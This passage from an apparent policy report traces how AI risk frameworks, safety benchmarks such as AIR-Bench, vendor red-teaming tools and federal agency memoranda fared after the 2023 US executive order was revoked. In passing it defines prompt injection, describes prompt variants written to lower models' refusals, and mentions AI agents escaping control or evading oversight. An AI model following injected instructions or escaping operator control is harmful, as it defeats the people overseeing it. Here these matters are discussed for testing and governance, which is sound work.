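NIST has accepted the task but does not seem to have completed it. In July and August 2026, a year after the instruction, the online copies of the framework and its roadmap still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. NIST's main topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), takes its present name from the administration's new term for AI. The page still listed the framework under its old title when NIST last changed it, on 30 September 2026.

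How much NIST has to cut depends on how it reads the instruction. A narrow reading requires few changes. NIST would have to reword or delete one category, Govern 3, which concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models, which is closely related to climate change but not the same thing. The executive summary mentions equitable outcomes and sustainability, and NIST could keep or remove either.

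On a broad reading, NIST would also remove Measure 2.11, under which organisations evaluate fairness and bias. The 2020 Act makes that difficult. NIST can drop the vocabulary of diversity programmes, but it could hardly stop covering bias unless Congress amended the law.

The Action Plan mentions only the AI RMF, although the Profile has more of the material targeted for removal. The Profile's twelve risks include environmental impacts, harmful bias and information integrity, which covers large-scale misinformation campaigns. NIST could remove these too if it decides that the Profile, as a companion to the AI RMF, has to match it.

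In February 2026, ten trade groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to keep the framework, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). The signatories included the American Bankers Association, TechNet and the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation. Lobbyists told Axios that companies had spent time and money on the guidelines and feared losing the parts that officials considered "woke" or associated with Biden. They also worried that a broad rewrite would disrupt existing compliance work and prompt states to write their own versions.

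The framework acquired users who then defended it, as policy feedback theory predicts. But they were defending a document they had used for three years, and there seems to have been no comparable campaign for the order itself. The groups also argued that the framework was an ideal way to carry out Trump's priorities, so they were trying to attach it to the new rule-maker, as intermediary theory would suggest. The letter's effect is unclear. NIST had not published a rewrite six months later, but such revisions are often slow.

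### New guidance on other foundations

NIST has kept writing guidance on AI risks under Trump, citing other authorities for it. In November 2026 it published a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. The workshop was about AI incidents, which include harm from misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), gives the Action Plan as the reason for the work. The Action Plan is therefore both an instruction to cut the AI RMF and the authority for new work on safety.

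Other new guidance builds on older NIST frameworks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, gives ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents might get out of control during training or testing. It refers throughout to controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. That framework also began with an executive order, which Obama signed in 2013. Congress wrote NIST's role in the framework into statute in 2014, which it never did for the Generative AI Profile, and the framework has since outlasted several changes of president.

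The testing centre, now called CAISSI, has also returned to the subject of AI 800-1. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without one, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift was central to AI 800-1 because a model adds to the risk of misuse only if it helps people do harm they could not easily do otherwise. A developer who had built uplift tests from the old draft would have lost the document they cited but still have useful tests.

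A guidance document's number and terms can change even when its content continues. NIST's standard vocabulary of attacks on machine learning was numbered AI 100-2. The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is numbered SP 2400-102 and uses the administration's term "SI" throughout. NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until 18 December. Crosswalks that cite the old number will soon point to a superseded edition, although no one has revoked the document.

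### How to make a crosswalk

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for mapping one document to another. They developed it for cybersecurity and privacy but expect it to work for other subjects. They observe that many existing mappings record only that two items are related, not whether the items are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they just overlap.

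In this method, mappers first write down the purpose: who will use the table and why, which kinds of items it covers, which direction it runs, and how complete it should be. They then choose a style of relationship. Finally, they compare the items pair by pair and record their reasons, preferably starting with a sample that other experts review. Scarfone and colleagues advise against listing every weak connection, because a table full of them is of little use.

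The simplest style is what they call a concept crosswalk, a bare list of pairs. A more informative one borrows from set theory and has five relationship types:

- *Equal*: A and B are the same, though not necessarily in wording.
- *Subset of*: B contains everything in A and more.
- *Superset of*: A contains everything in B and more.
- *Intersects with*: A and B overlap, but each has something the other lacks.
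- *No relationship*: A and B do not overlap.

The mapper also has to state a rationale for the items' similarity, which can be syntactic (their wording), semantic (their meaning) or functional (what happens when someone carries them out). The relationship between two items may depend on which rationale the mapper picks. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks have nearly identical items about managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two items intersect under a syntactic rationale but are equal under a semantic one, provided that both terms refer to the same people.

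Another style records how one item helps to achieve another. An item may be an *example of* how to achieve the other when there are other ways, *integral to* achieving it, or a prerequisite that *precedes* it. The distinction between the first two matters to a company that wants credit for a test, because the company has to run a test that is integral to a requirement but could have done something cheaper if the test is only an example of how to meet it.

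People often want to chain crosswalks. They have a table from A to B and another from B to C, and would like to read off the relation between A and C. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, since each table has its own purpose and assumptions. Even when both tables use the same rationale, ordinary set logic permits only some of these inferences:

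| A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | Same as B to C |
| Subset of | Subset of | Subset of |
| Subset of | No relationship | No relationship |
| Subset of | Intersects with | Uncertain |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Uncertain |

The "intersects with" relationship causes the most trouble. If item A covers bias and privacy, item B covers privacy and security, and item C covers security and theft, then A intersects with B and B with C, but A and C have nothing in common. A crosswalk that shows only the links, without the type of relationship, might lead readers to assume that A and C are related.

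NIST also has instructions for outsiders who want to submit mappings to its public catalogue. But the method is optional, and many of the tables in circulation are bare lists.

### Crosswalks in use

Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. The regulator and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and the AI RMF in October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed the order. The crosswalk therefore could not have depended on the order, and the order's revocation in January 2025 did not affect companies that use the crosswalk to show American customers their Singaporean test results.

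Japan's government issued its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST then compared them with the AI RMF, covering terminology that April and content in September. Japan published version 1.1 of its guidelines in March 2025, before any change to the AI RMF, so anyone using the 2024 crosswalk has to check whether the items they rely on have changed.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets the standard, but it cannot be certified against the AI RMF. A crosswalk between the two therefore lets a company reuse its AI RMF work when it seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The standard belongs to international standards bodies, so the US president cannot revoke it.

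The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, six months after the revocation. It contains 243 controls, specific measures an organisation can put in place and check. The association mapped them to ISO/IEC 42001 and the Generative AI Profile, so it evidently still considered the Profile worth citing after the order behind it was revoked.

Some crosswalks have needed updates for reasons unrelated to the 2023 order. The *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), by the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, maps the AI RMF to what US financial regulators expect. For years the main banking text was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of statistical models. SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The guide, which the consultancy last reviewed on 17 October, uses SR 26-2 and still maps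 it to version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

Data Science & Engineering Experts call the AI RMF the "common spine" that lets one compliance programme answer several regulators. The firm sells such programmes, so it has a commercial interest in this view, and it concedes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. But the description explains why the bankers signed the letter to Lutnick. If ten tables match their items to the same AI RMF subcategory and NIST deletes or renumbers it, all ten need repair. A revision of the AI RMF could therefore affect nearly all the tables, while the revocation affected only those that cited the order.

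### One row, followed back to the order

Suppose a bank has a customer chatbot, and one of its controls is a red-team test of the chatbot's resistance to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in the text a model reads so that it follows them instead of the operator's. The bank's compliance staff trace the control back through three links.

| Link | Relationship | After the revocation |
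|---|---|---|
| From the control to a Profile action: red-team the system against several kinds of attack, including prompt injection | Subset of (functional) | Unchanged |
| From the Profile action to AI RMF Measure 2.7: evaluate and document security and resilience | Subset of (functional) | Unchanged |
| From the Profile to section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of the order: write a companion to the AI RMF | None of NIST's five types, because the section is only the reason the Profile exists | Gone |

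The first two links are about content. Testing for prompt injection is part of what the Profile suggests, and red-teaming is one way to evaluate security. The revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 changed neither fact. According to the table of inferences above, the control is also a subset of Measure 2.7, so the bank could cite the AI RMF directly instead of the Profile.

The third link is about authority, and losing it has limited effects. The bank can no longer describe its test as part of a current presidential programme. NIST no longer has an order to keep the Profile up to date, so the list of attacks may fall behind what attackers do. But the chatbot still needs testing, and a customer or examiner who accepts the AI RMF as a reference will accept the row. The bank never had a reporting duty under the order, since it did not train the underlying model.

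Developers of very large models could re-map some of their tests from the order to the Profile. Of the dangers listed in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the Profile covers weapons and, under information security, automated cyberattacks. None of its twelve risks is about a system escaping human control, perhaps because NIST considered this speculative in 2024. The order had listed self-replication tests among the results to report, but the Profile had no specific entry for them, so a developer that ran them only because of the order no longer had a reason to.

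The federal government has since supplied part of a replacement. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. They advise developers to monitor for such activity, shut it down, and verify that containment works before resuming. A developer could cite the practices as a reason to test for loss of control, although they are voluntary and mostly concern how to handle incidents.

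### Counting independent anchors

An entry in a crosswalk keeps its support as long as at least one independent anchor remains. Anchors are independent if their authority ultimately comes from different texts. If one anchor takes its authority from another, the two count as one.

A single decision can undo two anchors that draw on the same order. Suppose a test has two anchors, each with a one-in-five chance of losing its authority within four years. If the decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1/5 × 1/5, or one in 25. If both anchors draw on the same order, and that order has a one-in-five chance of being revoked, the chance of losing both is also one in five, so the second anchor gives the test no extra protection.

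The Generative AI Profile and SP 800-218A both drew their mandate from section 4.1 of the order, and after the revocation both were subject to the same White House review. A compliance officer who relied on a test in 2024 because it appeared in both documents was therefore exposed to a single policy change. Also citing the frameworks these documents extend, the AI RMF and the Secure Software Development Framework, could have reduced that risk, since neither came from the order.

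A text's legal force depends on where its authority comes from, so two texts can have the same wording and still be independent. If a legislature copies a definition from an executive order into a statute, the statute does not lapse when the president revokes the order. If the statute only refers to the order's definition, lawyers may have to argue about what the reference now means.

Two anchors can also be independent under one policy change but not under another. The AI RMF does not depend on the 2023 order, so it was a safe second anchor when the order was revoked. But NIST maintains both the AI RMF and the Profile, and NIST answers to the president through the Commerce Department. An instruction to NIST, such as the one in the Action Plan, could therefore affect both. To withstand such an instruction, an entry needs support from outside the federal executive, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or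 a state regulator.

An insurer that tests its pricing model for unfair discrimination can cite the AI RMF, which lists fairness as one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It can also cite the model bulletin of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. According to Data Science & Engineering Experts, these regulators expect insurers to test for such discrimination. If NIST weakens the passages on fairness, the insurer will have to edit one column of its crosswalk table, but it will still have to explain its test results to state regulators.

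## Benchmarks and commercial tests built from the order's text

In 2024 a group of researchers used policy documents, including the 2023 order, to write a new benchmark. Several of them worked at VirtueAI, a company that sells a testing service with many of the same categories. Both the benchmark and the service outlasted the order. The revocation affected them very little, because nearly every risk in them that came from the order also appeared in another source.

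### How the researchers turned policies into 314 risks

The benchmark is based on a taxonomy of risks from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which drew on eight government policies and 16 company policies. Of the government policies, five came from China, two from the EU and one, the 2023 order, from the United States. The company policies came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and were mostly terms restricting how customers may use a model.

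The researchers read every document line by line and noted each risk they found. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented risks. They then grouped similar passages and gave each risk a single name. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified person's review. Google's terms for its Gemma models banned unlicensed practice of the same professions and accounting. The researchers recorded the shared risks once, with both companies as sources, and listed accounting as a separate risk.

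This produced 314 specific risks. The researchers sorted them into 45 mid-level categories, such as fraud or automated decision-making, then into 16 broader groups and finally into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

The total of 314 risks depends on how finely the researchers divided each subject. They combined three kinds of discrimination with 20 personal characteristics, such as age and religion, to get 60 risks, and combined privacy violations with types of data to get another 72. These 132 risks are 42% of the total. By contrast, the passage on workers in Biden's order lists six harms, which another team could have turned into six risks or one. The researchers made four of them into risks for workers: undermining their rights, worsening job quality, encouraging undue surveillance and causing harmful disruptions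 to the labour force.

### How the benchmark works

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the taxonomy into 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each risk. Language models drafted five to ten prompts per risk, which people then edited, typically over two or three rounds. One early draft asked for a decision on a client's loan based on credit score and income. The edited version described a bank customer with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000 who wanted to borrow $50,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote two kinds of variation meant to make a model less likely to refuse, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appealed to an authority, such as cybersecurity experts.

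GPT-4o also graded the answers, with separate instructions for each risk:

- 1 if the model refuses
- 0.5 if the answer is ambiguous, or avoids the request without refusing it
- 0 if the model helps, even if it adds an ethical disclaimer

A model's refusal rate is the share of its answers that score 1.

To check the grading, five of the researchers scored 1,716 answers themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. An earlier benchmark that used one set of grading instructions for all categories had reached 0.69. But the human graders had helped to write the benchmark and followed the same scoring rules as GPT-4o. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o applied the rules much as the researchers intended, though a regulator might still disagree with the rules.

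In 2024 Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. Refusal rates ranged from 15% for Databricks's DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. The researchers also scored the models on only the categories they had found in the 2023 order. No model refused consistently across all of these categories, and privacy and automated decisions were among the weakest.

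### How much the revocation removed

The nominal loss is the share of categories that cite the revoked text, and the real loss is the share that cite only that text.

| What is counted | Lost with the order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level categories that cite the order | 20 of 45 | 44% |
| Mid-level categories that cite only the order | 1 of 45 | 2.2% |
| Specific risks in that one category | 4 of 314 | 1.3% |
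| US government sources | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The figure of 20 comes from a caption in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, and the benchmark paper also uses it. The text beside the caption gives 16, which would make the nominal loss 36%. The real loss is the same either way, because harm to workers was the only risk drawn solely from the order.

The two losses differ so much because the sources overlap. Automated decision-making, for instance, appears in the order, in EU and Chinese regulations, and in company policies, so it had several independent sources. The researchers had chosen sources that were likely to overlap because they wanted a common vocabulary across countries and companies. A benchmark written from the order alone would have had a real loss of 100%.

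Even the loss of the worker category is doubtful. The taxonomy paper did not find the category's four risks in any company policy or other regulation. But in an appendix to the benchmark paper, Zeng and colleagues wrote that both the order and the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibit harm to workers. If they were right about the AI Act, no category was really lost. "Prohibit" is too strong for the order in any case, because Biden's passage set out a principle for agencies to follow. A developer whose model did badly on these prompts broke no rule even in 2024, when the order was in force.

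Deleting the category would barely change a model's overall score. If every risk has the same number of prompts, removing four of the 314 risks can move the average by at most 4/314, or 1.3 percentage points. The change would be that large only if the model got every worker prompt wrong and every other prompt right, or the reverse.

However, the benchmark no longer measures how well models fit US government policy, because its scores on the order's categories compare models with a revoked text. A multinational can still point to European or Chinese rules for many of those categories, but a purely American developer can point only to company policies.

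The real loss is also small because the taxonomy left out some of the order's most unusual provisions. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model included the ability to evade human control, and section 4.2 asked for the results of self-replication tests. None of the 45 categories covers either. The taxonomy mostly lists things people should not use a model to do, and a model escaping control is not a user request. The researchers also excluded responsible scaling policies, in which developers describe the dangerous capabilities that would affect whether they release a model. Tests for loss of control had fewer sources besides the order, so they were more vulnerable to its revocation, but a count based on this taxonomy misses them.

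### What has changed since

The researchers said in 2024 that they intended to update the taxonomy as policies changed. Stanford, which hosts the leaderboard, has folders for two new releases dated 6 and 20 February 2025, within about a month of the revocation. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the benchmark paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Its title still describes the risk categories as coming from regulations and policies.

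In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) introduced a larger revision of the benchmark that updates itself. A program searches 16 government and policy sources for new text. A language model picks out the clauses about harms that a prompt could test and matches each to an existing risk or proposes a new one, and people review the results. In 2024, the original team had refused to let language models do the sorting.

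The update added 21 risks, including autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, for a total of 335. The new risks came from 31 policy clauses, ten of which are in NIST's Generative AI Profile, a product of the 2023 order. The update therefore still drew indirectly on the order a year and a half after Trump revoked it.

The matching and adding steps do not remove a risk when a government revokes its source. The four worker risks stayed in the benchmark, and *AIR-BENCH Live* still reports scores for them. GPT-4o scored 0.12 on harm to workers and 0.57 overall. Without the worker prompts, its overall score would be about 0.575, assuming the category still has four risks. A benchmark that only grows will probably contain more and more tests whose original source has lapsed. This could mislead readers who take the categories as a list of current rules, though it does little harm to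 those who want to know how a model behaves.

Developers and researchers also still use the 2024 version. LLM Stats' *AIR-Bench* page, which collects published results, lists a score of 0.88 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. The taxonomy omits Microsoft's own policy because it was too general.

### VirtueRed

VirtueAI sells VirtueRed, an automated red-teaming service. A customer connects a model, chooses tests and receives a report of the failures. The benchmark paper lists VirtueAI among the affiliations of five of its twelve authors, and many of VirtueRed's tests have the same names as risks in the taxonomy.

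An April 2026 copy of VirtueAI's *VirtueRed Usage Guide* divides the tests based on regulation into three sets: the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and "AI Company Policies". None is named after a US government text, but "AI Company Policies" has eleven headings that closely follow the section titles of the 2023 order, in the same sequence.

| Heading in the guide | Tests | Section of the order |
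|---|---|---|
| Best Practices for AI Safety and Security | 16 | 4.1 |
| Managing AI in Critical Infrastructure | 13 | 4.3 |
| CBRN Threats | 1 | 4.4 |
| Synthetic Content Risks | 4 | 4.5 |
| Promoting Innovation | 1 | 5.2 |
| Promoting Competition | 2 | 5.3 |
| Supporting Workers | 4 | 6 |
| AI in Criminal Justice | 2 | 7.1 |
| Government Benefits and Programs | 4 | 7.2 |
| Civil Rights in Broader Economy | 6 | 7.3 |
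| Protecting Consumers | 11 | 8 |

The contents also fit the order better than they fit company policies. The set includes the four worker risks, which appear in none of the company policies examined in the taxonomy paper, and has no test for harassment, which appears in all of them.

Judging from the headings and contents, VirtueAI most likely built this set from the order, and the set was either renamed later or misnamed from the start. An earlier, dated version of the guide could show whether the name changed and, if so, whether it changed before or after the revocation.

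The name might not match for several ordinary reasons. Someone could have swapped two labels when copying them from the taxonomy, which has both government and company sources. VirtueAI could also have dropped the order's name because it was out of date, as customers would expect. The new name is also roughly accurate, since companies do ban many of the uses these tests cover.

VirtueAI also lists the four worker risks under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring. Article 5 bans most emotion recognition in the workplace but has no general rule on job quality or labour-force disruptions. VirtueAI may simply have followed the benchmark paper, which says that the AI Act prohibits harm to workers. The researchers wrote that in 2024, months before the revocation, so the classification need not have been an attempt to replace the order.

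Other parts of the EU list also match the Act only loosely. The list puts guns and nuclear weapons under Article 5, which does not mention them. It puts the failure to label AI-generated content under Article 52, which contained the labeling duty in earlier drafts, but the final Act has it in Article 50. At least some of the categories may therefore have been assigned to articles before the Act was final.

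For a customer, the tests matter more than their names. All but about ten of the 64 tests also appear, sometimes in slightly different words, in the guide's two EU sets, so VirtueRed could have dropped the "AI Company Policies" set and kept most of its content. This fits intermediary theory's prediction that intermediaries who already serve several regulators change least. It is weaker evidence that vendors look for a new rule-maker after losing one, because the researchers had included EU law from the beginning.

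The names matter when a customer shows the report to someone else. A company that says its model passed tests on "AI Company Policies" would be wrong about where some of the tests came from. If an auditor asked which company policy covers labour-force disruptions, the company might not be able to answer.

### Dynamo AI's use of the order

Other vendors used the order to advertise products they already had. Two days after Biden signed it, *Navigating AI Security in Response to the White House Executive Order* (Saxena, 2023) presented Dynamo AI's testing platform as a way to meet the new expectations. Saxena was the company's head of product marketing. The platform attacks a customer's language model to see whether it leaks private data, and generates reports for managers and regulators. Saxena connected the reports to the order's requirement that developers describe their safety measures.

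That requirement applied only to developers of dual-use foundation models. Saxena describes Dynamo AI's customers as financial institutions, hardware companies and other large organisations, most of which probably did not train such models. The order gave those customers a reason to take testing seriously but did not require them to report.

Dynamo AI had sold its tests since early 2023, before the order was issued. The same post also mentions the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. The order was therefore one of several policy documents the company used in its marketing, and the tests did not take their categories from it. The post remained on the company's website, still describing the order as new, alongside December 2025 news that the US Army had chosen Dynamo AI for a risk-management project.

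Dynamo AI's survival is weak evidence of the order's importance, since the company would probably have had a product to sell without it. VirtueRed is more informative because its headings keep the order's structure. Two vendors are too few to show how the whole market for AI tests responded.

### Whether a score can show compliance

Zeng and colleagues wrote that their benchmark "enables direct assessment of AI models' adherence to specific regulatory frameworks". If so, a company could run the prompts and show the score to a regulator. But a refusal rate measures how a model responds to harmful requests, and most of the texts behind the taxonomy are about what organisations do.

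A model gets full marks on undue surveillance of workers if it refuses to design a surveillance scheme, even though the company that runs it may still be tracking its own staff's every keystroke with other software. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark built from regulations, has the same limitation. It turns duties such as human oversight into written scenarios in which someone tries to evade them, and says that testing models this way does not establish whether an organisation meets its real-world obligations.

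The law may not require the model to refuse. A model gets full marks on the loan prompt if it will not decide on the customer's application, but a bank can lawfully use AI in lending if it meets conditions such as human oversight, which the prompt cannot test. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark treats the model as the whole system, although in practice there may be a human reviewer, and that refusing everything may not be ideal.

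A category can also come from a part of a law that imposes no duty. The taxonomy paper found 23 categories in the EU's two laws, but the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven of them. The rest appear in places such as recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's aims. The benchmark paper counts eleven categories as high-risk or unacceptable under the Act. A score for "EU compliance" would therefore depend heavily on which paper's count it used.

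Public benchmarks may also miss what regulators most want to know. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Among the questions relevant to the code, benchmarks devoted an average of 61.6% to models making things up and 31.2% to unreliable performance. No question tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The paper concluded that public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show compliance. Its sample contained general tests of knowledge and reasoning that were not designed for the code. It did not include AIR-Bench, but AIR-Bench would not have filled the gap on loss of control.

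Even for the risks a benchmark does cover, a high refusal rate does not translate directly into a low level of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% mainly reported simple pass or fail rates, without accounting for how likely or severe the harm was. They suggest multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

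*estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence*

They tried this with AIR-Bench results for Claude 3 Haiku, another 2024 model, which refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity. In a collection of real chats, about 500 messages per million concerned self-harm and 1,400 hate or toxicity. By the formula, the model would fail to refuse about 11 requests per million on self-harm and 69 on hate. Failures on hate would be about six times as common, although the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points. The calculation assumes that users' requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, which may not be true, and it ignores how much damage each answer does.

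The middle score of 0.5 causes another problem. A model that refuses half the prompts and helps with the other half averages 0.5, and so does a model that gives only ambiguous answers. The second model's score would rise to 1 if an analyst counted ambiguous answers as safe, or fall to 0 if the analyst counted them as harmful. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran AIR-Bench 2024 and four other suites on 26 small models. On AIR-Bench, many answers were ambiguous, and the ranking changed substantially depending on how they counted them. Some models scored 0.5 because they wrote too poorly for the grader to tell whether they were being helpful. Larger models gave far fewer ambiguous answers, so the problem mainly affects companies that use small ones.

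With the largest models, it can be unclear what the benchmark has tested. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores don't show how the models would behave if someone stole their weights and ran them without the filters, though a regulator might accept them because customers also go through the filters. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model avoided this problem by disregarding safeguards.

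A benchmark score is more useful when a policy document calls for testing. For instance, results on AIR-Bench's cybersecurity prompts could go into the security record that Measure 2.7 of the AI RMF calls for. In NIST's mapping terms, the benchmark would be an *example of* how to meet that item, because other tests could also meet it. Shaik and colleagues point out that neither the AI RMF nor the EU AI Act requires a particular benchmark.

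A score would also have been useful under the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order, which a developer could have met even by reporting a poor score.

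## Testing conditions attached to federal money

A company can ignore a voluntary guide or a published benchmark, but not the terms of a contract it wants to keep. The federal government uses AI, buys software and funds much of the country's research, and it can make testing a condition of each. Biden's 2023 order led to such conditions for agencies' own AI systems and for the synthetic DNA that federally funded laboratories buy. An order he signed in 2021 led to one for the software that agencies buy.

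Trump's budget office replaced the AI rules within three months of the revocation. The White House took until November 2026 to replace the DNA rules. The budget office ended the software rule in January 2026, and agencies now decide for themselves what to ask of suppliers.

### Two memoranda on agencies' own AI

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), usually known as M-24-10, set the minimum practices that section 10.1 of the 2023 order had called for. Shalanda Young, Biden's budget director, issued it in March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI they covered.

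The memorandum stayed in force after the revocation until Trump's budget director replaced it on 3 April 2025, ten days after the 60-day deadline for revising it. The replacement was M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

| Item | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI |
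| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use. Results should show that benefits will follow and risks are under control | Testing and a risk mitigation plan that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data quality and risks, with special attention to underserved communities | Purpose, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights, with a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
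| Independent review | By an office that did not help develop the system | By a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Human review and new tests at least once a year | Periodic human review and testing where feasible, with no fixed interval |
| Bias | Compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities | Plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination, with no required comparison |
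| Waivers | From the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | The same, plus an exemption for small pilots |
| Chief AI officers | Required | Required, at a slightly lower minimum grade in small agencies |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

Much of the second memorandum repeats the first. Both apply only where an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action, so neither covers a system that gives staff minor background information. Agencies often cannot inspect a vendor's model, so both memoranda let them test it by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by sending the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back. Under both, a chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

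Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much Vought kept, while the White House (2025) announcement quotes an official who promised to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The table partly supports both descriptions, since the list of practices is similar but several have become looser.

Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit claims as probable fraud, and staff stop payments largely because of the flag. Either memorandum would require the agency to test the model before using it, have someone outside the project review it, and normally give claimants a way to appeal. Young's also required the agency to compare the model's performance across demographic groups, consult affected communities, and notify people when the model led to a decision against them. Vought's requires it to describe any data about legally protected groups and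 plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination, which it could probably do without measuring whether the model wrongly flags one group more often than another.

The exemption for pilots also loosens the requirements. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but Vought doesn't specify how many users or months that allows. The chief AI officer has to certify each pilot, and should apply the minimum practices where practicable. An agency could try to avoid testing by keeping a system in the pilot stage, though the officer has to keep a central record of the certifications.

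These officers have an awkward job because they promote AI within their agency, oversee compliance with the testing rules and can waive those rules. According to MeriTalk, a White House fact sheet described their new role as "change agents and AI advocates". Young had also told the officers to promote AI and oversee compliance, but put more weight on managing risk.

### Whether agencies complied

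Compliance is hard to judge from outside because agencies mostly report on themselves. They publish their plans, yearly inventories of AI uses, and summaries of waivers. OMB can ask for more documents, but neither memorandum requires testing by anyone outside the agency. The public record also has gaps because neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, and the Defense Department does not have to list its AI uses individually.

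There was also little time to observe agencies following Young's practices, which were compulsory for only four months before Vought replaced them. OMB could give an agency up to a year longer to comply for a particular system. An agency that met the December 2024 deadline would have had to do its first yearly retest by December 2025, eight months after the requirement ended. Vought's new deadline was sixteen months after the old one, so an agency that had missed the first deadline could wait another year without breaking the new rules.

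### What the statutes explain

OMB could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. Vought notes that the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed in his first term, "required the issuance of this memorandum". The Act also requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A second statute, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, requires the yearly inventories and deals with AI in federal contracts.

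The scope of the memoranda shows the same statutory basis. Biden's order did not bind independent regulatory agencies, but Young's memorandum did, because she used the broader definition of "agency" in the two Acts. Vought used it too. M-24-10 was therefore based on the two Acts as well as the 2023 order, and Trump could not revoke the Acts.

If the statutes explain why OMB replaced the rules, the parts that survived should be the parts Congress asked for. This is true of the compliance plans, the inventories and the remaining language on discrimination, which Vought ties to the 2020 Act. OMB dropped the group comparisons, the duty to notify people and the right to opt out of AI decisions, none of which Young had tied to a particular statute.

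But Vought also kept things that the statutes do not clearly require, including most of the testing. The chief AI officers are the best example. Young cited section 10.1(b) of Biden's order as the reason to appoint them. The post survived because Vought instead cited Trump's order of January 2025 and Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in government.

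Vought treated one of Biden's definitions similarly. Young had defined "AI model" by citing the 2023 order, and Vought copied the order's full definition word for word without citing it. He did not define red-teaming.

The statutes therefore explain why there had to be a memorandum and some of what is in it, but not why Vought kept pre-deployment testing when he could have required much less. The simplest explanation is that an administration that wants agencies to use more AI still needs to know whether the AI works. Trump's 2020 order also let officials present testing as his own policy rather than Biden's.

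### Buying AI

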